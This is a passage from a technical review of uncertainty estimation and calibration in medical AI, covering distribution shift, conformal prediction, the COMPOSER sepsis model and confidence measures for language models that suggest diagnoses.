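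The labels are another reason for doubt because, according to Harris and colleagues, they reflected each person's medical history, not whether AF was present during a particular 25-second recording. The people without AF also came from a separate group recorded during exercise tests, so a network could score well partly by recognising exercise. These results help show how different metrics behave, but they are weak evidence about which method a clinic should choose.

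### Blood pressure in patients the networks had seen

The blood-pressure test was much larger. It used 51,720 ten-second recordings from 1,293 surgical patients, all of whom had other recordings in the training data. Bench and colleagues checked coverage and the CRPS, and they also calculated the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). This sorts recordings by stated standard deviation and compares the typical error in each bin with the typical stated value. An ENCE of 0.10 means that the two differ by 10% on average. The results for systolic pressure with ResNet were:

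| Method | Coverage, target 95.4% | ENCE | CRPS (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.8% | 0.133 | 6.63 |
| Dropout | 96.2% | 0.062 | 5.99 |
| Ensemble | 96.9% | 0.103 | 6.18 |
| Quantile regression | 93.6% | 0.096 | 6.78 |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 95.1% | 0.082 | 6.16 |
| Ensemble, isotonic regression | 95.2% | 0.084 | 6.16 |
| Quantile regression, temperature scaling | 95.2% | 0.052 | 6.77 |
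| Quantile regression, isotonic regression | 95.2% | 0.058 | 6.72 |
| Single network, conformal | 95.5% | 0.049 | 6.62 |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 95.3% | 0.066 | 6.78 |

All the corrections brought coverage to within half a point of the target. They barely changed the CRPS, because they left the estimates almost unchanged. Dropout had the best CRPS mainly because its estimates were the most accurate, with an average error of 8.4 mmHg. The conformal version of the single network had the lowest ENCE but an average error of 9.3 mmHg, so a developer who looked only at the ENCE would choose the less accurate model. The ranking changed again with AlexNet, where quantile regression with isotonic regression had the lowest ENCE, at 0.016. The corrections generally did not help for people new to the networks.

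Errors should scatter widely even when the stated uncertainty is right. With a true standard deviation of 10 mmHg, about 8% of errors are smaller than 1 mmHg and 5% are larger than 19.6 mmHg, so one error is weak evidence about whether the 10 was correct. Bench and colleagues also plotted each error against its stated uncertainty and took the wide scatter as a sign that the estimates were unreliable for individual recordings, but the scatter alone doesn't show this.

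A better test with these data would be to count each patient's misses. Each patient has 40 test recordings on average, so 95% intervals should produce about two misses per person. If some patients had ten or more, their intervals would be too narrow, and the evaluator could look for a shared trait that a clinician would know beforehand.

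## Recognising a patient the model was not built for

Developers fit both a model's predictions and its uncertainty estimates to data from past patients. If a new patient, scanner or signal differs from that data, a problem called distribution shift, both can be wrong, and the stated uncertainty may look the same as usual.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested whether classifiers of white blood cell images stay calibrated when the equipment changes. They took 15 networks already trained on large image collections and added to each a simple classifier that sorted cells into five types. The average expected calibration error was 0.004 on new images from the same source and 0.35 on three collections made with other equipment. The classifiers gave high probabilities to wrong answers on these three collections, and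 two of the networks mistook most lymphocytes for neutrophils.

Temperature scaling fitted on the original source barely reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other collections, to 0.32. The probabilities were already well calibrated on the original source, so the best temperature was close to 1. Fitting a temperature to labelled cells from each new collection reduced the ECE to 0.07.

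A hospital that checks only discrimination can miss the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that when the same pathology slides were digitised on different scanners, calibration varied with the scanner even when the AUROC stayed largely the same.

### What has changed, and what can correct it

The remedy depends on what differs at the new site. Suppose the patient mix changes, but people with the same findings still have the same outcomes. A blood-pressure interval of plus or minus 20 mmHg might contain the true value for 95% of people under 65 and 70% of older people. Its coverage, the share of all patients whose true value it contains, would be 90% in a hospital where a fifth of patients are older and 82.5% where half are. Developers can correct the average coverage by giving older calibration patients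 more weight.

Disease frequency can also change, for example when a model moves from a specialist clinic to general practice. If ill patients have the same range of findings in both places, and healthy patients do too, the model still ranks people equally well but its probabilities are too high. The correction is

new odds = stated odds × (odds of disease at the new site / odds of disease in training).

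If half the training patients were ill and only 10% are ill at the new site, the multiplier for the odds is 1/9, so a predicted risk of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 50%.

The hardest case is when the relation between findings and disease changes. A new treatment can lower the risk of people whose records look the same as before. A new scanner can have a similar effect, because the same pixel values now come from a different kind of cell.

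| What changes | What must stay the same | Correction | Data needed from the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Outcomes among people with the same findings | Reweight the calibration patients | Findings only |
| Disease frequency | Findings among the ill, and among the healthy | Multiply the odds | The new frequency |
| Relation between findings and disease | Nothing in particular | Recalibrate or retrain | Findings with confirmed outcomes |

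The wrong correction can make a classifier worse. Sharma and Tapadiva applied a standard correction for disease frequency to their blood-cell classifiers, in 18 combinations of image collection and cell mix. It reduced average performance in all 18, because the main problem was the change in the images. Adjusting the image features to the new collection's averages worked better, but only if each predicted cell type counted equally, because otherwise the most common type dominated the averages. Equal weighting improved average performance in all 18 combinations, but the ECE fell only from 0.35 to 0.29.

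Several things usually change at once when a model moves to a new hospital. As a stress test, Eniolade applied the five kidney-disease models trained on patients from Vellore to 97 patients from a Boston hospital. Their conformal lists contained the right diagnosis for only 21% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%, and the ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. Little in the lists indicated this failure. Logistic regression listed exactly one diagnosis for every patient and was right for 23 of the 97, which is also the number who had kidney disease, so it probably labelled everyone as ill.

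The AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58 in Boston, which is close to random scoring. Kidney disease was less common there, at 23.7% of patients compared with 62.5%, but a change in frequency alone would not have affected how well the models ranked patients. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for all the Boston patients, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. This may not fully explain the fall. The models still had creatinine, which Eniolade used to define kidney disease, so they should have ranked patients much better than chance. The two hospitals may have recorded some inputs differently, for example in different units. The result shows how badly coverage can fail without any warning, but not how these models would perform in a hospital that supplied all their inputs correctly.

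### Blood pressure in people new to the networks

Bench and colleagues ran a second blood-pressure test with no patient in more than one part of the data. They trained the networks on 1,158 surgical patients, calibrated them on 45 others and tested them on 144 more. The average systolic error was about 12.4 mmHg, only about a sixth lower than the 14.9 mmHg from always guessing the training median.

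The team tested intervals at two levels, which should contain the true value 68.3% and 95.4% of the time. These are the coverages for systolic pressure with ResNet, calculated from the ratios of actual to target coverage that the team reports:

| Method | Target 68.3% | Target 95.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64.9% | 94.1% |
| Single network, conformal | 58.9% | 95.2% |
| Quantile regression | 64.9% | 94.8% |
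| Quantile regression, conformal | 60.8% | 94.7% |
| Ensemble | 68.3% | 95.9% |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 63.5% | 93.8% |

The 68% conformal intervals achieved only 86% to 89% of their target coverage. The wider conformal intervals came close to their targets, as did the ensemble's intervals before any correction. Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage when patients are exchangeable, so the shortfall needs an explanation.

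The likeliest cause is the calibration set. It had 16,200 recordings, but 360 came from each of only 45 people. If a network reads one person's pressure badly, it will probably do so in most of that person's recordings. A standard formula converts such clustered data into an equivalent number of independent recordings:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the total, *m* is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between two recordings from the same person. Here ρ describes whether the interval contains the true pressure. Bench and colleagues do not report it, but if it were 0.3, the 16,200 recordings would be worth about 149 independent ones.

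With 16,200 independent recordings, chance would make coverage vary around 68% with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so a shortfall of 7 to 9 points would be almost impossible. With 149, the standard deviation is nearly 4 points, and the limited number of test patients adds a little more. This makes the shortfall about two standard deviations, which is unusual but plausible.

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and conformal prediction all used the same 45 people for calibration, and all three lowered the coverage of the 68% intervals for systolic pressure, with both network designs. This would happen if the networks' errors were typically smaller for those 45 people than for the 144 test patients. Very large errors for a few of the 45 could still have kept the 95% intervals wide enough.

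Bench and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test patients may have differed too much. They also mention that they may have applied the corrections incorrectly, and they draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients. Results for each patient would help settle the question.

Developers can avoid the clustering by drawing one recording at random from each calibration patient. The scores are then exchangeable with one from a new patient, provided the patients are too. But with only 45 scores, actual coverage at the 68% level would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Reducing this variation would take more patients, not more recordings from the same ones.

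### A displaced sensor

Even when a patient resembles those in the training data, their signal may not. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, trained two detectors on wrist recordings from 34 heart-attack patients in rehabilitation. One was a neural network that used the raw pulse signal, and the other used measures of pulse irregularity and an index of signal quality.

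The team tested both on 260,000 simulated signals, each 25 seconds long. Some were clean, and the rest contained 4, 8 or 12 seconds of interference from a displaced device, forearm motion, hand motion or poor skin contact. A displaced device did the most damage. The results for 12 seconds of displacement, with conformal lists built for 90% coverage, were:

| | Raw-signal network | Rhythm-based detector |
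|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, clean signal | 92% | 94% |
| Sensitivity, displaced device | 40% | 63% |
| Flagged as uncertain, clean signal | 3% | 7% |
| Flagged as uncertain, displaced device | 6% | 34% |

Half of the test recordings had atrial fibrillation (AF), and the raw-signal network missed 60% of these. It flagged only 6% of all recordings. Even if every flagged recording had been a missed AF case, the network would still have missed almost half of the AF recordings without flagging them.

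The rhythm-based detector's advantage depended on the coverage level. At a 95% coverage target, the raw-signal network flagged 27% of clean recordings and the rhythm-based detector only 2%. The network's output never fell below 0.16, so at high coverage the software could seldom rule out AF. A model can therefore flag many recordings because of the range of its outputs, without being able to recognise bad signals. Developers should check how many errors the flags catch. At 90% coverage, discarding flagged recordings removed 36% to 64% of the rhythm-based detector's false positives when there was interference, but only 6% to 12% of the network's.

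Simulation let the team change one thing at a time, which would be difficult with real wrists. Real interference may be more varied than the simulated interference, and the detectors might have performed better with training data from more than 34 people.

### Checking the input

Software can check for a bad recording before the model uses it. A quality gate for a pulse sensor might measure how closely the waves resemble normal pulses and prompt for a new recording if the match is poor. Pathology software can check a slide for folds, bubbles or blurred areas. These gates are useful because the remedy is often simple, but a clean recording from an unfamiliar kind of patient will pass. A gate can also reject recordings from some patients, such as those with a tremor, more often than from others.

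Developers need to test the detectors that screen a model's inputs. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that researchers compare artefact detectors on a benchmark of about two dozen slides, although some of the underlying models were trained on tens of thousands. A benchmark that small can't reliably distinguish detectors whose performance differs only slightly.

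Range checks compare each input with the values in the training data. They can catch a misplaced decimal point, and a related check for missing inputs would have stopped the kidney models in Boston. But range checks miss abnormal combinations of individually normal values. For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) normally rise and fall together. If one is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below, both pass a range check, although one is probably a mistake.

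A distance check can detect this. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient is from the average, allowing for correlations between inputs. For two inputs measured in standard deviations from the average, *x* and *y*, with a correlation of *r*, it is

distance² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²).

If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5, while a patient who is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of about 6.7.

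For images, a distance check, like local calibration, depends on the features a network extracts. It can't detect a change in the relation between findings and disease, since the new patients look like the old ones. Some patients far from the average are also easy to diagnose, so a strict distance limit will reject some correct predictions.

### Disagreement between networks

Separately trained networks tend to make similar predictions on data like their training data and may differ on other data, so developers can use disagreement as a sign that a case is unlike the training data. Recent tests on medical images moderately support this.

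*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trained models to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then tested them on slides from a different cohort. An ensemble's uncertainty still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but a single model's was not always enough to do so. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) tested the same task at unfamiliar hospitals. It added a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible versions of the model, to a network already trained on pathology images. Compared with neural networks and a faster approximate method, the classifier reduced the ECE by up to 88% and the rate of missed cancers by up to 90%, with the largest gains at unfamiliar hospitals.

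Results from CT scans were less encouraging. In *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026) used five networks to detect bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. On 930 test patients, the AUROC was 0.90. Removing the 20% of patients on whom the networks disagreed most raised it only to 0.91, and raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.83 to 0.86. Most of the errors were therefore among patients on whom the networks agreed fairly well.

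Small tumours may be part of the reason. The test included 197 patients from a public collection that the team had not used for training. All had liver metastases, and the networks missed 30 of these patients. Nearly half of the tumours in those 30 were smaller than a cubic centimetre. If none of the networks can detect a tumour, their predictions will agree even though they are wrong. Sensitivity also varied between the four European hospitals that supplied most of the data, from 90% in Kaunas to 50% in Umeå, but Umeå had only eight test patients with metastases, so its figure is very uncertain.

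### Reweighting the calibration patients

Reweighted conformal prediction doesn't try to recognise unfamiliar patients individually. It adjusts the threshold for a new population, by giving each calibration patient the weight

*w*(*x*) = how common findings *x* are at the new site / how common they are in the calibration set.

The method then sets the threshold from the weighted scores. *KMM-CP* (2026) explains that this restores average coverage if patients with the same findings have the same distribution of outcomes at both sites, and if every kind of patient at the new site could also have appeared in the calibration set. The method therefore can't correct for a change in treatment or a new definition of the disease.

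Even when both conditions hold, a few patients can have too much influence. Suppose people over 90 make up 2 of 1,000 calibration patients but 10% of patients on a new ward. Each of the two gets a weight of 50, and together they account for a tenth of the total weight. For a list with 90% coverage, those two patients could determine the threshold. If the calibration set had nobody over 90, no weighting could represent that age group.

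Developers usually also have to estimate the weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports that the method can fail badly when the weights are estimated, or when some types of patient are much more common at the new site. It proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly more coverage than required.

Coverage can also look adequate on average but be too low for the patients who most need a warning. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found this pattern with everyday photographs, a tenth of which were corrupted. Standard conformal lists included the correct label for 90% of images overall, but for a smaller share of the images where the model was least reliable.

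Errors can cancel between hospitals in the same way. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals. They chose a measurement that some hospitals recorded much more often than others and set separate thresholds for patients with and without it. With logistic regression, coverage in the worse group moved 1.9 percentage points closer to the target when they pooled all the test hospitals, but only about 0.5 points closer when they assessed each hospital separately and averaged the results. Most of the difference arose because pooling let coverage that was too high at one hospital offset coverage that was too low at another.

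One of the models, XGBoost, had overall coverage of 89.5%, but its lists included death for only 16% of the patients who died. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised that 16% to 91%, but the lists then included both death and survival for 64% of patients. A hospital considering a model should therefore ask for its coverage at each test site and for each outcome, and how often its lists exclude an outcome.

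### COMPOSER and the indeterminate patient

The COMPOSER model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and withholds its prediction when a patient's data look unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed it at the University of California San Diego and described it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021). Every hour, a network condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other details into a short list of numbers. COMPOSER compares this list with two sets of stored examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The developers chose these examples partly by how complete the data were and how well the model had predicted them.

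For each set, the software calculates how different the new patient is from the stored examples, then does the same for every stored example. The *p*-value is the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If 30 of 1,000 are, *p* is 0.03. If *p* is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient indeterminate for that hour. Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction here to test whether a patient is familiar, which doesn't guarantee that the calculated risk is right for patients who pass.

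Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on data from two American health systems. It labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the hourly records without sepsis and about 8% of those with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every record labelled indeterminate during the period when an alert could have helped.

In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. But the reported share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms. COMPOSER also handles old and missing measurements differently from the ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting unfamiliar patients.

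The similarity measure compares the direction of two lists of numbers but not their size, so a list with every number doubled counts as identical to the original. A patient with early sepsis can also look much like one with a minor illness, and will then pass the check and may get a low score.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after two San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER in December 2022. An alert told nurses when a patient's risk was high, and in just over half of cases they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. The study covered 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 in the 145 days after it.

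In-hospital mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for season, existing trends and severity of illness predicted mortality of 11.4% without COMPOSER, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. Boussina and colleagues therefore estimate a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths.

More than half of that estimate comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The prediction is plausible, because the later period was mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the observed fall of 0.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1 point, so chance could easily explain it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both departments introduced the system at the same time, so the study has no comparison group from the same months. Staff training or extra attention to sepsis could have contributed to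 the fall. Boussina and colleagues did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The study evaluated the alert programme as a whole, so it cannot show whether the indeterminate label saved anyone. An indeterminate patient gets no risk score and so should trigger no alert, and at the bedside may look the same as a low-risk patient. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest separating indeterminate patients by the reason for the label, so that missing data could prompt a laboratory test. They also suggest reviewing the model if the share of indeterminate patients rises.

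*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that keeps the rejection step and adds a check for patients whose scores fall in a range where alarms are seldom right. For these patients, a language model evaluates 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.

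## Getting usable uncertainty from language models that suggest diagnoses

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a description of a patient, it can suggest a diagnosis even if nobody trained it for that disease. Most classification methods assume a fixed list of possible answers, such as ill and healthy, and give each one a probability. A language model can write any diagnosis and word the same one in several ways. The description may also leave out the finding that would settle the case. Software can check whether a risk calculator is missing an input because the calculator has a fixed list of inputs, but a written case history has no such list.

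### The probability of the words

At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

Suppose a model would answer "pulmonary embolism" 40% of the time, "blood clot in the lung" 30%, "acute PE" 10% and "pneumonia" 20%. The first three answers are the same diagnosis, so that diagnosis has a probability of 80%, but its most likely wording has only 40%. Long answers also have lower probabilities. An answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only 59%.

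Multiple-choice exams avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, published in 2025, reports that on 2,487 questions the letter's probability had a better Brier score than the model's stated confidence for every model tested. For GPT-4o, the best of them, the score was only slightly better, at 0.09 against 0.10. All these models are now old, and many newer ones write out their reasoning before they answer. The final letter may then have a probability near 1 given that reasoning, even though a second run could reach a different letter.

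### Confidence that the model states

A simpler option is to ask the model how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to six models, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100. The averages across specialties were:

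| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of at least 0.02 by chance, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is not meaningful. Specialties differed more, with an average error of 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

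A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help identify mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, a 2026 study of breast tissue images, found this problem together with overconfidence. When masking left the models with an accuracy of about 50%, their average stated confidence was 67.6 out of 100, and it differed by less than one point between right and wrong answers.

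### A better Brier score with a worse calibration error

Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, tested two newer models on autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 each received a photograph and clinical details for 200 patients, 50 with each of four diseases. For each patient, the models had to choose one disease, give a probability for each of the four, and separately rate their confidence as low, moderate or high. Biopsy results, which the models did not see, helped establish the true diagnosis.

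Claude was right for 92% of patients and Gemini for 86%. Claude also had the better Brier score, 0.047 against 0.056, but its expected calibration error was three times as large, 0.251 against 0.083. The stated confidence helps to explain why:

| Stated confidence | Claude: cases | Claude: right | Gemini: cases | Gemini: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 92 | 72 | 52 |
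| High (80–100%) | 88 | 88 | 128 | 120 |

Claude was underconfident. Of the answers it gave with moderate confidence, 98% were right, when only 50% to 79% should have been. Calibration error counts this as heavily as overconfidence. The Brier score also depends on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

Two invented models show how the scores can diverge. Out of 100 cases, model A assigns 70% confidence to its answers in 90 cases and is right in all of them. It assigns 40% in the other 10 and is right in two. Model B assigns 86% in every case and is right in 86.

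| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 86% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.29 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.101 | 0.120 |

Model A is more useful than model B. A developer with a calibration set could raise model A's 70% to nearly 100% and lower its 40% to 20%, which would cut the Brier score to about 0.016. This kind of correction can't help model B, because it gives every patient the same number.

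The real difference in Brier scores is less certain than this example suggests. Its 95% interval ran from −0.021 to 0.002, so it could be due to chance, but the difference in calibration error was clear. The Brier score also averages over all four diseases, while the calibration error covers only the top diagnosis. For the top diagnosis alone, the Brier scores were 0.104 and 0.109.

If a clinic had sent Claude's 18 low-confidence cases to a specialist, it would have caught 14 of the model's 16 errors. With Gemini, it would have needed to send 72 cases to catch 20 of 28 errors. The task was easier than a clinic's because the models only had to choose among four diseases. Comparing the two models' answers would also have missed some errors, because both models misdiagnosed the same 12 cases of linear IgA disease as mucous membrane pemphigoid.

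### Agreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it receives the same case several times. The software follows three steps:

1. Generate several answers, with a setting that lets the wording and content vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can judge this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

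Suppose ten answers consist of four "pulmonary embolism", three "blood clot in the lung", one "acute PE" and two "pneumonia". If each wording counts as a different answer, the entropy is 1.85 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 80% and 20%, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits.

Grouping answers by clinical category can remove the apparent uncertainty altogether. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports 500 answers from Mistral Large to a case of ischaemic heart disease. In one set-up, the answers had three different wordings, which gave an entropy of 1.145 bits. All three belonged to the same clinical category, so the entropy after grouping was zero.

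*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes how a hospital might use the method. The software submits each question about an image to the model 15 times, uses the same model to group the answers, and rejects the question if the entropy is too high. This requires generating 15 answers instead of one, plus the grouping.

Entropy can be misleading when each answer lists several possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools all the diagnoses from repeated answers before calculating the entropy. If every answer lists the same three diagnoses, each makes up a third of the pool, and the entropy is at its maximum for three diagnoses even though the answers agree completely. Developers can avoid this by comparing only the top diagnosis from each answer,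 or by comparing whole lists.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared uncertainty measures on clinical questions. Semantic entropy performed best overall and worked well even for small models. How well stated confidence worked depended more on the model's size. But semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions about medical research. Measuring confidence by the share of answers that agreed gave a calibration error of 0.445, because the answers often agreed on something false. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an error of 0.167.

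Developers therefore have to calibrate the share of agreeing answers against cases with confirmed diagnoses, as they would any other score, before treating it as the probability that an answer is right.

### Training a separate predictor

A developer with access to a model's internal numbers can use them to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions about common misconceptions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92, while semantic entropy, based on five answers per question, had an AUROC of 0.58. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for semantic entropy because it targets errors that models make confidently. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and a hospital would have to check that the probe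 works on the hospital's own cases.

CURA applies a similar idea to risks estimated from clinical notes. The outcome is yes or no, so wording doesn't matter. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, trained small medical language models on discharge summaries from the MIMIC-IV database. They then froze each model and used it to turn every note into a list of numbers. From that list, 32 small networks estimate the risk, and CURA averages their estimates. Training combines three penalties:

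- The first penalises a low probability for what actually happened. It weights the two outcomes differently, a common way to make a model pay more attention to a rare one.
- The second compares the entropy of the predicted risk with the size of the error, so a confident mistake is expensive.
- The third finds the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes and pulls the prediction towards the share of them who had the event. The pull is strongest when those patients' outcomes were mixed.

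The table gives Brier scores for one of the models, BioGPT. The last column shows the score from giving every patient the average risk, calculated from how common each event was.

| Event | Frequency | Ordinary training | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
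| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA beat ordinary training on all five events, and it also beat dropout and ensembles. For deaths within seven days, it raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.892. Yet giving every patient the average risk would have scored better every time, including on the logarithmic score. A model that ranks patients well can score worse than that baseline only if its stated risks are badly wrong, so CURA's probabilities still need correcting.

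The uneven weighting in the first penalty is a likely cause, because extra weight on a rare event inflates its predicted risk. The second penalty can lower the predicted risk. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, this penalty is smallest on average when the model predicts about 5%. Some of CURA's improvement may therefore come from these two distortions offsetting each other. Wang and colleagues did not compare CURA with isotonic regression or temperature scaling, which are much simpler.

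They also report a lower rate of false reassurance on four of the five events, meaning the share of patients who had the event even though the model's predicted risk and its uncertainty were both below 0.1. Because the uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted risk, both conditions hold only when the predicted risk is below about 1.3%. A model that overstates everyone's risk will put few patients below that threshold, so a low rate of false reassurance is weak evidence of good calibration.

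### Lists of free-text diagnoses

Conformal prediction works on multiple-choice exam questions, as it does whenever the possible answers are fixed, but the lists it produces may be too long to help. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais. Overall coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting. With a 90% target, the average English list kept 63% of the options for Qwen and 86% for Jais, while the average Arabic list kept 78% and 89%. Keeping a random 90% of the options would reach the same coverage. Coverage also varied by subject, and Qwen's fell to 78% for surgery questions in Arabic.

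When the model answers in free text, the software has to build the list of possible diagnoses from sampled answers. It groups the answers by meaning, starts with the largest group, and adds others until it reaches a threshold set on calibration cases. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the usual score is undefined for a calibration case in which no sampled answer was right.

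Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, shows that coverage can't exceed the share of patients whose correct diagnosis appears among the samples. If that share is 80%, no threshold can give 90% coverage. Calibrating only on those patients restores the 90% guarantee for them, but overall coverage may then be as low as 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and the clinician can't tell which patients the guarantee covers. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear among the samples. On general, non-medical questions, average coverage was 74% where the classifier predicted that it would and 65% overall.

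The ceiling matters most for rare diseases. A diagnosis with a 2% chance of appearing in each answer will be missing from all 15 answers about 74% of the time. A doctor who must not miss haemorrhage should therefore ask the model about it directly instead of relying on its absence from the list to rule it out.

### Withholding an answer

MedBayes-Lite runs a language model 15 times with dropout, averages the probabilities, corrects them with temperature scaling and withholds the answer if their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is too high. Hossain and colleagues tested it mainly on small models that choose between options rather than write text. On 3,683 exam questions, it cut the calibration error of one, PubMedBERT, from 0.255 to 0.023. Temperature scaling alone cut it to 0.081.

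At the same confidence threshold, the model answered 10% of questions with the method, down from 54% without it, and accuracy on those answers rose from 57% to 82%. The method ranked answers by reliability no better than the original model did. Most of the gain in safety came from answering fewer questions, which a stricter threshold on the original model could also have achieved. Confidence hardly changed when the researchers corrupted vital signs and other numbers in the questions, so the method would probably miss a mistyped blood pressure.

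Large language models can also abstain in words, but often don't. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from exam questions and added the option "I abstain", but the models seldom chose it. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that offering such an option made abstention safer, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

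The prompt can greatly affect whether a model gives a diagnosis when it lacks the evidence for one. In a test reported in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the skin lesion in 200 photographs. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. When instructed to describe the image first, it declined to give one for 72%.

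### Missing information

Language models can diagnose much less accurately when part of a case is missing. In *MedClarify* (2026), hiding the laboratory results lowered diagnostic accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, hiding the imaging lowered it by 16.6, and hiding the symptoms lowered it by about 7.

A missing result doesn't always matter, however. If a patient needs two points on a risk score to qualify for treatment and already has three, an unknown item that can only add points won't change the decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish such cases from undecidable ones. Most errors were premature conclusions. In 102 of the 125 errors that the researchers classified, the model assumed a plausible value for the missing item. In another 18, it refused to decide, or reached a more severe conclusion, merely because something was missing.

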